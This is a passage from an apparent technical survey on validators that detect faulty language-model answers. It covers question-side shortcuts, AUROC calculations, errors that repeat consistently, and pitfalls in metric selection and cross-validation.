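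Seo and colleagues' own figures conflict with the assumption that the question's and the model's contributions add. They treat a confidence score as nearly pure model-side information because a single number can hold little about the question. On the original ParaRel questions, confidence under an ordinary prompt had an AUROC of 0.710, which is 0.210 above guessing, and the question alone was 0.326 above guessing. If the effects added, the two together would reach 1.04, but an AUROC cannot exceed 1. The probe reached 0.888, and subtracting the question-only score leaves only 0.062 for the model side.

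A different calculation avoids the ceiling. It uses the same normal model as the earlier example of combining two metrics. If question-side and model-side information are independent within the faulty and sound groups, the best weighting adds their squared separations:

d² = d_Q² + d_M², with AUROC = Φ(d / √2).

For the original ParaRel questions, the question-only AUROC of 0.826 corresponds to d_Q = 1.33, and the probe's AUROC of 0.888 corresponds to d = 1.72. This gives d_M = 1.09, so the model-side information alone would have an AUROC of 0.78. In the new domains, the same calculation gives 0.69.

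The subtraction suggests the opposite trend, since the model side's contribution doubles from 0.062 to 0.128. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes rely more on model-side information when the question contains fewer clues. Under the normal model, that information weakens on Mintaka (from 0.73 to 0.70) and HotpotQA (from 0.75 to 0.73), as well as on ParaRel. The assumptions behind these figures are unlikely to hold exactly, because a model's confidence is often lower in subjects that are hard for it. But the rise in the gaps may come from the subtraction itself, so it is weak evidence that the probes changed what they relied on.

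The paper presents its method as a case of Shapley analysis, which divides a joint result among the factors that produced it. A full Shapley value averages over the orders in which the factors could be added. Adding the model side last gains 0.062, while adding it first gains 0.210, if confidence stands for the model side. The average is 0.136, more than twice the credit the paper gives the model side.

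The question-only AUROC is informative even when it isn't subtracted from the detector's score. A detector score of 0.888 shows much less when sBERT scores 0.826 than when sBERT scores 0.55.

It is less clear how far these results apply to validators that read finished answers. For instance, Seo and colleagues did not test agreement among samples. They also exclude confidence scores from the subtraction, but a single number can carry plenty of question-side information. In the history and science example, the validator's only number identifies the subject. If history answers vary more from sample to sample than science answers do, agreement will also partly measure the subject.

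The finished answer adds evidence beyond the question. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict whether answers to multiple-choice exam questions were right. Predictions were more accurate when the input included the chosen option as well as the question, and more accurate still when it included the whole written response. For a predictor trained on the records of eight base models, adding the chosen option raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Part of that gain comes from the predictor's own knowledge of the right option, which a validator that sees only output metrics doesn't have.

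Xiao and colleagues also argue that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness. Given only the question, Llama-3-70B predicted with 77.6% accuracy whether it would answer correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy. But Llama answered 78.3% of the exam questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about as well. These two figures therefore can't show whether either model had useful information.

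### An earlier parallel in translation

Researchers in machine translation met the same problem several years earlier. *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* (Sun, Guzmán and Specia, 2020) examined quality estimators, which predict how much editing a translation needs. Its main estimator was built on BERT, a pretrained language model, and read the original sentence and the translation directly instead of using output metrics. The researchers retrained it on only one of the two sentences and compared how well each version's predictions correlated with the editing that professional translators had done.

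Across eight test sets, an estimator given only the original sentence reached on average 79% of the full estimator's correlation, and one given only the translation reached 90%. For English to German in 2019, the full estimator's correlation was 0.423, and the version given only the original sentence reached 95% of that without access to the translation it was supposed to judge.

An estimator takes a question-side shortcut when it recognises source sentences that are easy to translate. An estimator that reads only the translation doesn't take this shortcut, because it judges the output, but it can check little more than fluency. It cannot tell whether a fluent sentence means the same as the original.

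Some of the clues were specific to the dataset. The English-German sentences came from computer manuals full of instructions such as "Click X to go to Y". About 37% of the translations contained a double quotation mark, and 74% of those needed almost no editing, so an estimator could do well by looking for quotation marks.

Sun and colleagues also tested an older estimator that resembles the validators discussed here because it works from 17 computed features. Its correlations usually dropped more than the newer estimators' when it had only the original sentence or only the translation, but they were also lower when it had both, at 0.27 to 0.40. On one English-German set, it did better with only the features of the original sentence than with all 17.

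They also paired translations with the wrong original sentences and relabelled every pair as needing complete rewriting. They report correlations near zero and conclude that the estimator ignores meaning. Those correlations are hard to interpret, because a correlation is undefined when every label is the same.

Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (2021), in *Pushing the Right Buttons*, ran a clearer test by making small changes to good translations. Some changes, such as removing punctuation, kept the meaning, while others altered it. The estimators had been trained on newer data with more varied text. The best of them generally scored translations lower when the meaning had changed, so they were not relying on the original sentence alone. But they did badly when a negation was removed. For example, changing "he had not intended to offend Buddhism" to "he had intended to offend Buddhism" lowered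 the score only from 0.83 to 0.82.

### Adding question-side information on purpose

Mbacke and colleagues treat the question as a resource, giving the validator the base model's record on similar past questions. To find the k nearest neighbours in a labelled reference set, they compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The validator then receives

x = (s₁, …, s_c, y₁, …, y_k, ȳ, σ_y, r₁, …, r_k, r̄, σ_r).

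Here s₁ to s_c are uncertainty scores for the new answer. Each y is 1 if the base model answered that neighbouring question correctly and 0 if not, and each r is the neighbour's similarity to the new question. The remaining four entries are the means and standard deviations of the y and r values. The list has c + 2k + 4 entries, so with k = 20 neighbours and c = 5 scores there are 49. The 44 neighbourhood entries don't depend on the new answer.

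The table shows AUROCs for GPT-4.1. The second column uses self-rated confidence and the neighbours, and the third adds scores computed from 20 extra samples.

| Questions | Self-rated confidence | With neighbours | With neighbours and sampling scores | Best sampling score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.747 | 0.770 | 0.645 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.735 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
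| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.911 | 0.653 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.667 | 0.782 | 0.769 |

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the full validator reached 0.774, compared with 0.715 for self-rated confidence. Adding the neighbours first produced 0.020 of that gain, and then adding the sampling scores produced the other 0.039. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the neighbours helped only when combined with the sampling scores.

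Averaged over all four datasets and three sizes of GPT-4.1, adding the neighbours raised the AUROC by 0.015, and adding the sampling scores raised it by another 0.057. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining uncertainty scores. The size of each contribution is uncertain, because Mbacke and colleagues did not test the full validator with only the neighbours removed.

This is much less than the question alone achieved in Seo and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that self-rated confidence already reflects the difficulty of the subject, so the neighbours add less. Another is that the questions within a set such as SciQ are similar in format. Mbacke and colleagues also tried giving the validator the question's whole embedding, but this did not consistently improve results.

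The neighbours have an advantage over a fixed rule about subjects. If the base model improves at history, the developer can update the y values by relabelling its answers to the reference questions. But the reference set has to resemble the questions in use. Mbacke and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so their results don't show what happens when the questions change.

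Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tested exactly that. They take the hidden states at the end of the question, h_Q, and at the end of the answer, h_A. They then remove the part of h_A that points in the same direction as h_Q:

v = h_A − [(h_A · h_Q) / ‖h_Q‖²] · h_Q.

If h_Q is (1, 0) and h_A is (3, 2), then v is (0, 2). One validator used only v, and another used both v and h_Q. The table gives their AUROCs on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, averaged over four open base models.

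| Validator input | Trained on BioASQ | Trained on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without the question's direction | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| The same, plus the question | 0.841 | 0.705 |

Adding the question raised the AUROC by 0.065 when the training and test questions came from the same source, and lowered it by 0.050 when they came from different sources. The version with the question was also the best method in all 16 tests within a single dataset. Including the question therefore helps when the questions are similar to those in training, but a developer who expects new subjects would do better without it.

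Question-side clues can still work on new subjects. In the same transfer test, a validator that used only h_Q scored 0.711 and 0.730 on two of the base models, while one that used only h_A scored 0.661 and 0.724. Some signs of difficulty, such as an obscure name, may work in any field. h_Q also comes from the base model, so it may include model-side information about whether the model knows the answer. An older method that predicts from the question alone scored lower on the same two models, at 0.585 and 0.661, so the result depends on how the validator is built. Yao and colleagues ran these comparisons with a single random seed, which makes the smaller differences unreliable.

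### Routing work and judging answers

Clues in the question are fair evidence for deciding where to send it. If a base model gets 60% of history questions wrong, a developer has good reason to send them to a stronger model or a human expert. The validator doesn't need to read the answer, because the developer can route the question before the base model answers it. Xiao and colleagues also describe question-only predictors as useful for routing and for turning away questions that a model is unlikely to answer correctly.

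As with length, the link between subject and faulty answers can disappear when the questions, base model or prompt change, so the developer should keep labelling a small sample from each subject. The labels must also be correct. If history answers are labelled faulty only because the answer key is incomplete, sending them to an expert wastes the expert's time.

The subject of a question can supply the starting odds that a particular answer is faulty. Suppose ten samples disagree, and such disagreement is three times as common among faulty answers as among sound ones in both subjects. For a history answer, the odds of a fault start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and triple to 4.5, which is a probability of 0.82. For a science answer, they start at 0.1 to 0.9 and triple to 1/3, which is a probability of 0.25. A validator that ignored the subject would give both answers the same probability and would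 be miscalibrated for each subject.

A validator should not judge an answer by its subject alone. Withholding every history answer would also withhold 200 sound ones, leaving the people who asked those questions with nothing because the model had failed on others. A developer can check whether a validator relies on more than subject and format by calculating its AUROC within each subject and format. If an overall AUROC of 0.77 falls to 0.5 within every subject, using the validator is justified only for routing.

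Information about the question can't help a system choose among several answers to it. All the candidates share the same subject, format and neighbours, so only metrics computed from the answers can separate them. The same is true when a developer wants to know which of two base models answered a question better. If one model receives mostly history questions and the other mostly science, a validator that relies on the subject will rate the second model as more reliable even if the two are equally good at both.

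## Faults that leave no trace in the metrics

Metrics computed from the answer can also miss faults, because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, describe an exam question about a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease. Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, and kept choosing it when they shuffled the options. A validator that relies on agreement would rate this answer very safe.

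### What no validator can learn

Let π be the share of outputs that are faulty. Let f(x) be how common the metric values x are among faulty outputs, and g(x) how common they are among sound ones. Bayes' rule gives

P(faulty | x) = π f(x) / [π f(x) + (1 − π) g(x)].

If f and g are the same everywhere, they cancel, and the best possible validator gives every output the same fault probability, π. Its AUROC is then 0.5, even though it looks perfectly calibrated. Ten thousand more labels would only improve the estimate of π.

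Usually only some of the faults are hidden in this way. Suppose a share s of them is indistinguishable from sound outputs, and the validator detects the rest with an AUROC of A. Now draw one faulty and one sound output at random. With probability s the faulty one is hidden, and it ranks higher only half the time. Otherwise it ranks higher with probability A. The overall result is

AUROC = (1 − s)A + 0.5s.

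With A = 0.90 and s = 0.4, this is 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. Even perfect detection of the visible faults would raise it only to 0.80. A validator that detects every kind of fault moderately well could also score 0.74, so the overall figure doesn't show whether some faults leave no trace in the metrics.

The difference matters once the system starts withholding outputs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and 80 of those faults are hidden. A validator with A = 0.90 might catch 70% of the visible faults while flagging 10% of the sound outputs. It also flags 10% of the hidden faults, because they look like sound outputs. It therefore catches 84 visible faults and 8 hidden ones, with 80 false alarms. Of the 828 outputs that pass, 108 are faulty, so the fault rate has dropped from 20% to 13%. Two-thirds of the remaining faults (72) are hidden, and no threshold can separate them from sound outputs.

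### Misleading associations in the base model

A base model can produce such faults when its training data contain misleading regularities. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* tests this with invented people, which let the researchers control the regularities exactly. They generated 20,000 profiles, each with a name and six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. They tied surnames to attributes, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. The surname determined a person's attribute with probability ρ. Otherwise, the researchers drew it at random from all possible values.

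They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, each described in 50 different ways, and taught the models to answer questions. To test detection, they asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of strangers created by changing the middle names. Any answer about a stranger counted as faulty because the stranger did not exist.

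A larger ρ makes detection harder. Suppose there are 100 possible birthplaces. At ρ = 0, a surname gives no information about birthplace, so an ideal model spreads its probability evenly for a stranger and the entropy is 4.6. At ρ = 0.9, the same model gives one city a probability of about 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.8. For a person whose birthplace the model has memorised, the entropy is close to 0 in both cases. The gap between strangers and known people therefore shrinks by more than four-fifths, and imperfect training can easily hide what remains.

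The researchers tried perplexity, two entropy scores, a score based on the model's attention patterns, and linear probes trained on hidden states. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most were no longer usable. The same happened when the researchers continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on the invented profiles. The probes' failure is the most relevant to validators, because probes are trained on fault labels and still could not separate the two groups.

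An association with style had a similar effect. When the researchers tied one attribute, such as profession, to a fixed way of phrasing the question, perplexity's AUROC fell from almost perfect to very poor.

The researchers taught models with about 100 million to 1 billion parameters to reply "I don't know" to questions about strangers. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer of these questions and correctly answered fewer questions about known people, mostly because they wrongly refused them. Model size made little difference to either result. The experiment did not measure detection, and even its largest model is tiny by current standards, so it leaves open whether detection would improve with scale.

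The researchers could not set ρ for real models, so they took the factual questions in SimpleQA and measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer occur in the same Wikipedia articles. One question asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model gave the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.010 for the right one.

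On GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector got worse as the overlap increased, and in the fifth of the data with the highest overlap, most were barely better than guessing. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the researchers could measure only self-rated confidence and agreement among ten answers, and both rose with overlap. That is weaker evidence, because confidence in right answers may have risen just as much. Overlap is also a rough measure of misleading association, since true facts often link names that appear together.

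The paper supports these experiments with a theorem about kernel regression, a method that predicts from similar training examples. In one region of the input space, the label is the same 99% of the time. In another, two labels are equally likely. As the training data grow, a model that generalises well becomes confident throughout the first region, including on inputs absent from its training data, so a confidence threshold can't separate familiar inputs from new ones there. But confident predictions in that region are right 99% of the time, so a developer looking for wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs would miss only the remaining 1%. The researchers extend the result to language models by treating them as extremely wide networks, which is a large simplification.

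The link between surnames and birthplaces comes from the base model's training data and causes the fault itself. A shortcut that the validator learns from length or from the question comes instead from the labelled history, so better labels or different metrics can remove it. A validator with perfect labels and no shortcuts would still miss the surname fault if its metrics only measured the base model's confidence.

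### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors find errors that the base model repeats. They took each model's main answer and 15 more samples, and called a wrong main answer a self-consistent error if every sample meant the same thing. They then tested each detector on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied across samples, with equal numbers of both. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four open base models and two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA.

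| Detector | Varying errors | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.909 | 0.807 |

Of the three scores that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting varying errors and the worst at detecting stable ones. It did badly on stable errors partly because Tan and colleagues selected them for their lack of variation. Its AUROC on them is below 0.5 because some correct answers vary, and these get higher entropy scores than the stable errors. The mixture formula should therefore use 0.463 instead of 0.5. The drops for the other detectors are more informative, since the selection did not use their scores. The two probes had the highest AUROCs on stable errors, so the hidden states must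 contain some signs of error that do not appear in repeated samples.

Stable errors are common enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten samples were identical for about 12% of the false answers Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave on SQuAD. It proposes training the base model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain. This training could expose a guess that the model always words the same way, but not a false answer to which it assigns nearly all its probability.

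The share of stable errors also depends on the questions. Ganesh and colleagues compared two benchmarks on which models had similar accuracy, about 25% to 30%. On TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, most errors persisted when the prompt changed. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, changing the prompt changed more than half the answers but hardly affected accuracy. An agreement score should therefore detect errors much better on Med-HALT, although the base models are wrong about equally often on both. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detectors mainly detect consistency rather than correctness.

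Improving the base model can increase the share of faults that are hidden. Tan and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of stable errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 300 varying errors and 100 stable ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each. If the validator detects varying errors with an AUROC of 0.90 and does no better than chance on stable ones, its overall AUROC is 0.80 on the small model and 0.70 on the larger one, even though the larger model makes half as many errors.

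Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with different instructions. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate. Such confident errors occurred on 4% to 14% of the collected questions, depending on the model, the questions and the type of prompt.

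Between 9% and 43% of these errors were made with high confidence, even though Simhi and colleagues had set the confidence threshold to separate right from wrong answers as well as possible. The confident errors also recurred across prompts more often than randomly selected errors would, so they were not just noise around the threshold. Methods that withhold low-confidence answers did well on errors overall but much worse on the confident ones, where probes again did better.

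### Persistent errors and admitted ignorance

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sort wrong answers by how the model responds when asked the question again. They used up to 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and several levels of randomness. If any of these produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did, they called it a confabulation when the model never expressed doubt, and expressed uncertainty when the model expressed doubt at least once.

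*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) uses "confabulation" for arbitrary errors that change from sample to sample, which sampling methods are good at catching, but Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist.

They labelled the wrong answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B twice, first using only instructions to answer briefly, then adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". The detectors saw only the original question both times. The table shows the share of faults that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed on average.

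| Type of wrong answer | Share of errors, no invitation | Missed | Share of errors, with invitation | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

The detectors were best at finding the questions on which the model would admit ignorance. Kim and colleagues regard this as a failure because they reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, but it is still useful to a developer who wants to catch every wrong answer. The model may not have admitted ignorance in its original answer, since the label requires only that it did so under at least one of the prompts.

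Weighting each miss rate by its share of errors gives an overall miss rate of 34.8% under both labellings, as expected if the second only regrouped the same answers. The rise in the miss rate for confabulations, from 34.2% to 50.4%, therefore does not mean that the detectors got worse. The invitation moved most of the confabulations into the last row and left a small group that the detectors missed about half the time.

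Detectors differed widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. The averages also leave out false alarms, so a detector that flags nearly everything would score well. The comparison by type of metric is more useful for choosing what to measure. Detectors based on the doubt a model expresses in words were the worst at finding confabulations, and those based on internal states were the best.

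A developer could turn the invitation into an output metric by repeating the question with permission to say "I don't know" and recording whether the model withdraws its answer. In this data, the metric would probably expose many errors that look confident under an ordinary prompt. The developer would first need to check how often the model also withdraws correct answers.

### Whether different metrics would help

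A fault that leaves no trace in one set of metrics can become visible when a new metric is added. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out that semantic entropy and similar checks depend only on the base model's distribution of answers. If that distribution is equally concentrated for a right and a wrong answer, more samples will not distinguish them.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more revealing test that still uses only the base model. In one example, the model is asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. but did not play with the All-Stars. The model picks Clapton, who did play with the All-Stars, perhaps because it associates him strongly with Warner Bros. The method removes the most influential phrase and measures how the model's preference changes. If a misleading association caused the error, removing the phrase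 should shift the preference towards Stewart. A trained classifier then uses these changes to estimate whether the original answer was right.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ScientistQA asks about pairs of scientists, and its "known" subset contains only questions where a separate check showed that the model had the necessary facts. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with further samples. The last row gives the better of two versions of an evidence checker. On ScientistQA, the checker could read the scientists' full profiles.

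| Detector | ScientistQA | ScientistQA, known | TriviaQA | GSM8K (arithmetic) | DROP (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.518 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 | 0.593 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Removing key phrases | 0.794 | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Checking against evidence | 0.987 | 0.926 | 0.823 | 0.558 | 0.604 |

On the known subset, semantic entropy performed close to chance, while removing key phrases scored 0.910 with the same base model. Removing key phrases therefore exposed faults that semantic entropy missed. It suits errors caused by one misleading phrase, but did less well on arithmetic, where an error can build up over many steps. It also requires access to the model's internals and a second candidate answer for comparison.

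Outside evidence is the most direct way to expose a false fact that the base model has learned. It worked well on ScientistQA, but that is close to a best case because the profiles contain the facts that the questions are about. The checker did poorly on arithmetic and on DROP, where it had no such profiles and errors often lie in the reasoning. Kim and colleagues found that methods that supply outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of confabulations, compared with about 4% for uncertainty-based methods.

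When the output is a computer program, a developer can test it by running it. Suppose a base model writes a sorting function that drops repeated items, and makes the same mistake in all ten samples. The samples agree perfectly, but running the function on a list with a repeated number exposes the fault. The developer doesn't even need the right answer, only a check that the result is in order and has as many items as the input. Such a test finds only the faults that its inputs trigger. If the person who wrote the test also misread the request, it would pass a function that sorts upwards when the user wanted the list sorted downwards. Similarly, in mathematics, a calculator can expose a slip in multiplication but not a wrongly chosen equation.

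A second model can help detect errors that are specific to the first. Tan and colleagues gave the question and the base model's answer to another language model, trained a probe on its hidden states, and averaged that probe's output with the output of the base model's own probe. On stable errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.828 when the probes were trained on the other question set, and from 0.807 to 0.864 when they were trained on the same one. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B's stable errors, a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. A developer who can run the larger model could also consider using it to answer the questions.

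The method works because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. On the other 90.4%, Llama may have answered correctly, made different errors or been inconsistent. But a second model may not expose a misconception that both models learned from similar text. If it also supplies the fault labels, it may mark such errors as sound, and the measured fault rate will then omit them. Two models trained on the same biased profiles would probably both infer a stranger's birthplace from the surname, and only a record of the person's birthplace would show that they were wrong.

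## How to choose metrics and remove shortcuts

The faults a validator can detect depend on the metrics it receives. A developer should therefore first decide which faults matter, then write down how they could change each candidate metric. For example, disagreement among samples rises when the base model guesses, because guesses vary, and an evidence checker's score drops when a claim contradicts a source. The connection is harder to explain for punctuation, but *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) includes counts of commas and question marks in its detector's inputs. A metric with no stated reason may still work, but the developer should demand stronger evidence for it, because its correlation with faults is more likely to come from chance or a shortcut.

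The system must also be able to compute the metric when it needs a verdict. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) moved validators between English and Arabic and rescaled the metrics in each language using all the test outputs in that language. This needs no labels, but a deployed system could do it only after collecting a batch of outputs. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) scaled each metric within each of seven question sets, so someone has to assign a new question to a set before the validator can score the answer.

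A metric must not carry information that comes from the fault label. Suppose a support team records how long a reviewer spent on each answer. Reviewers spend longer on faulty answers because they correct them, so review time predicts the label very well in past data, but it isn't available when the validator has to decide. A weaker leak can occur when the label and the metrics are computed with the same tool. Bera and colleagues labelled an answer faulty if its sentence embedding was not similar enough to that of any reference answer, and several of their metrics also come from sentence embeddings. If embeddings handle some kinds of wording badly, answers with that wording can get both a wrong label and unusual metric values.

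### Measuring what each metric adds

A filter score rates each metric by itself. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses AUROC for this and passes the best metrics to a classifier. A metric with an AUROC far below 0.5 is also useful, since reversing it turns 0.28 into 0.72. Filter scores are quick to compute, but they don't account for overlap between metrics, so a developer who relies on them may select five versions of entropy.

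Filters that score each metric separately also miss metrics that help only in combination. Suppose longer answers and faulty answers both tend to contain more low-probability tokens, but length is unrelated to faults. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.5, so the filter discards it. Yet a validator needs length to determine whether twelve low-probability tokens are many or few for a given answer.

L1 selection, also called LASSO, considers all the metrics together. It uses the penalty λ Σ |w_j|, which Rottmann and colleagues applied to image segments. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero lowers the cross-entropy by more than λ per unit of weight. Once entropy is in the model, a second version of entropy lowers the cross-entropy very little, so its weight usually stays at zero.

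When two metrics are nearly identical, L1 regularization chooses between them largely by chance. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used L1 to select from the roughly 4,000 numbers in a language model's hidden state. Two hundred of them kept 98.3% of the full set's AUROC, but only four of the top 20 were the same across all cross-validation folds. L1 therefore returns one of many lists that would work, and the list is a poor guide to what causes the faults.

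To find out what a family of metrics adds, a developer can remove the whole family, retrain the validator and compare the results. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attention metrics alone gave an AUROC of 0.550 with LLaMA2-7B, metrics of agreement with the source gave 0.632, and both together gave 0.657. Adding attention to the agreement metrics raised the AUROC by 0.025, half of the 0.050 by which attention alone beat guessing. The comparison is worth repeating on other datasets. In *AURORA* (2026), removing the metrics based on skewness lowered accuracy on new datasets from 0.891 to 0.839.

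Small differences in such tests may be noise. When Bera and colleagues tested versions that used fewer metrics, the full set of 31 had an AUROC of 0.789, a set of ten had 0.766 and a set of four had 0.780. Their main result varied between random splits with a standard deviation of 0.010, which is about the same as the 0.009 gap between 31 metrics and four.

### Why permutation importance misleads

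Permutation importance avoids retraining the validator. The developer shuffles one metric's values among the test outputs, which breaks its link with the labels, and records how much worse the validator performs. According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), in a linear model with standardised features, this importance is the square of the metric's weight.

The worked example of logistic regression has weights of 0.9 for entropy and −1.1 for agreement. Treating the weighted sum as a linear model gives importances of 0.81 for entropy and 1.21 for agreement. If the developer then adds an exact copy of agreement under another name, the two copies can share the weight, −0.55 each, without changing any prediction.

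| Metric | Importance before copying | Importance after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Agreement | 1.21 | 0.30 |
| Copy of agreement | – | 0.30 |

Agreement has dropped from first place to well below entropy. A developer who deleted both copies because they looked weak would lose the validator's most useful information, but deleting one copy and retraining would lose none of it.

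Random forests and neural networks can produce the opposite error. Shuffling one copy of an agreement metric creates impossible outputs, with high agreement in one column and low agreement in the other. The training data contains no such cases, so the validator's predictions for them are unreliable and the metric may look more important than it is. In simulations, *TRIP* (2025) found much higher importance scores for correlated features under ordinary shuffling than under conditional shuffling, which preserves a feature's relation to the others.

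*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that conditional shuffling changes the meaning of the score. The score then measures what a metric adds to the others, so two exact copies would both score zero. Shuffling or dropping correlated metrics as a group avoids both problems.

### Selecting inside the training folds

Suppose a developer has 200 labelled outputs, 20 of them faulty, and tries 100 metrics that are unrelated to faults and to one another. With so few faults, the AUROC of each metric has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the developer can reverse the direction of any metric, the best of the 100 will typically reach about 0.69 by chance. Cross-validating after this choice will not reveal the problem, because the developer has already used the held-out outputs to choose the metric. *Molecular signatures from omics data* warns that selecting features on all the data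 can give perfect results even when the labels are random.

In *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, Demircioğlu (2021) used ten collections of features computed from medical scans to measure the bias from selecting features before cross-validation. Doing so raised the best AUROC by 0.02 to 0.15. For 100 prostate scans with 7,105 features each, the AUROC rose from 0.85 to 1.0. The bias tended to grow with the number of features per patient. In the only collection with clearly more patients than features, it was 0.04 and could have been due to chance. A validator with twenty metrics and thousands of labels is therefore at less risk of this bias than a probe that uses thousands of hidden-state values.

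In each round of cross-validation, the developer should set the scaling, select the metrics and fit the validator using only the training folds, then test it on the remaining fold. Different rounds may select different metrics, but the result is still valid because it estimates how well the whole procedure works. The developer then builds the final validator by running the same procedure once on all the training data.

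### Why predictive value is not enough

None of these selection methods can tell a fault signal from a shortcut, because both can produce the same numbers in the labelled history.

Bera and colleagues' validator may be an example of this. It had an average AUROC of 0.81 on Mistral-7B's answers to seven question sets, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. They conclude that combining metrics is essential. But when they trained and tested the validator within one question set at a time, the AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.75.

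The fault rate ranged from 27% to 85% between sets, so the set is a strong clue to whether an answer is faulty. The published sizes and fault rates imply that a validator using only the question's set would have an AUROC of about 0.78. This figure is approximate because the sizes add up to 6,017, while the paper gives a total of 7,617. Only about 11% of the pairs of one faulty and one sound answer come from the same set, so the pooled AUROC mostly measures how well a validator ranks answers from different sets.

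Their most important metric, the entropy of clusters of answers, is also suspicious. On its own it had an AUROC of 0.28, so higher entropy went with fewer faults. One would expect the reverse from a measure of uncertainty, but this could easily happen if the metric helps to identify the dataset a question came from. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage* avoids the problem by sampling equal numbers of faulty and sound answers from each dataset, so that predicting faults from the dataset alone is no better than guessing.

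A developer can also check whether a metric predicts faults consistently across sources, periods and base models. Suppose metric A has AUROCs of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.69 in three successive months, and metric B has 0.90, 0.88 and 0.45. A is the safer choice even though B has the higher average (0.74 against 0.70), because B's link with faults evidently depended on something that changed in the third month.

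Alansari and colleagues found that such links can shift a lot between languages. They trained small neural networks as validators on white-box metrics from six language models. For Silma, the validator had an AUROC of 0.70 when trained and tested on English and 0.79 when trained and tested on Arabic, but only 0.43 and 0.44 when trained on one language and tested on the other. For Phi-4-mini, a validator trained on English did as well on Arabic answers (0.78) as one trained on Arabic. Metrics from hidden states were the most consistent across settings, and those from token probabilities were the least.

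Testing whether a metric is stable across datasets can mislead in both directions. Length will pass the test if word-overlap labels penalise long answers in every dataset. A real signal can fail if its usual range differs between languages. Alansari and colleagues found that token probabilities are systematically lower in Arabic than in English, so a cut-off set on English answers would flag too many Arabic ones even if low probability indicates a fault in both languages.

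### Finding shortcuts and confirming them

A developer can also search for shortcuts directly. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automates this search when the model is a text classifier. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps a pattern only if a statistical test finds that it correlates with a label and a second test on held-out texts confirms the correlation.

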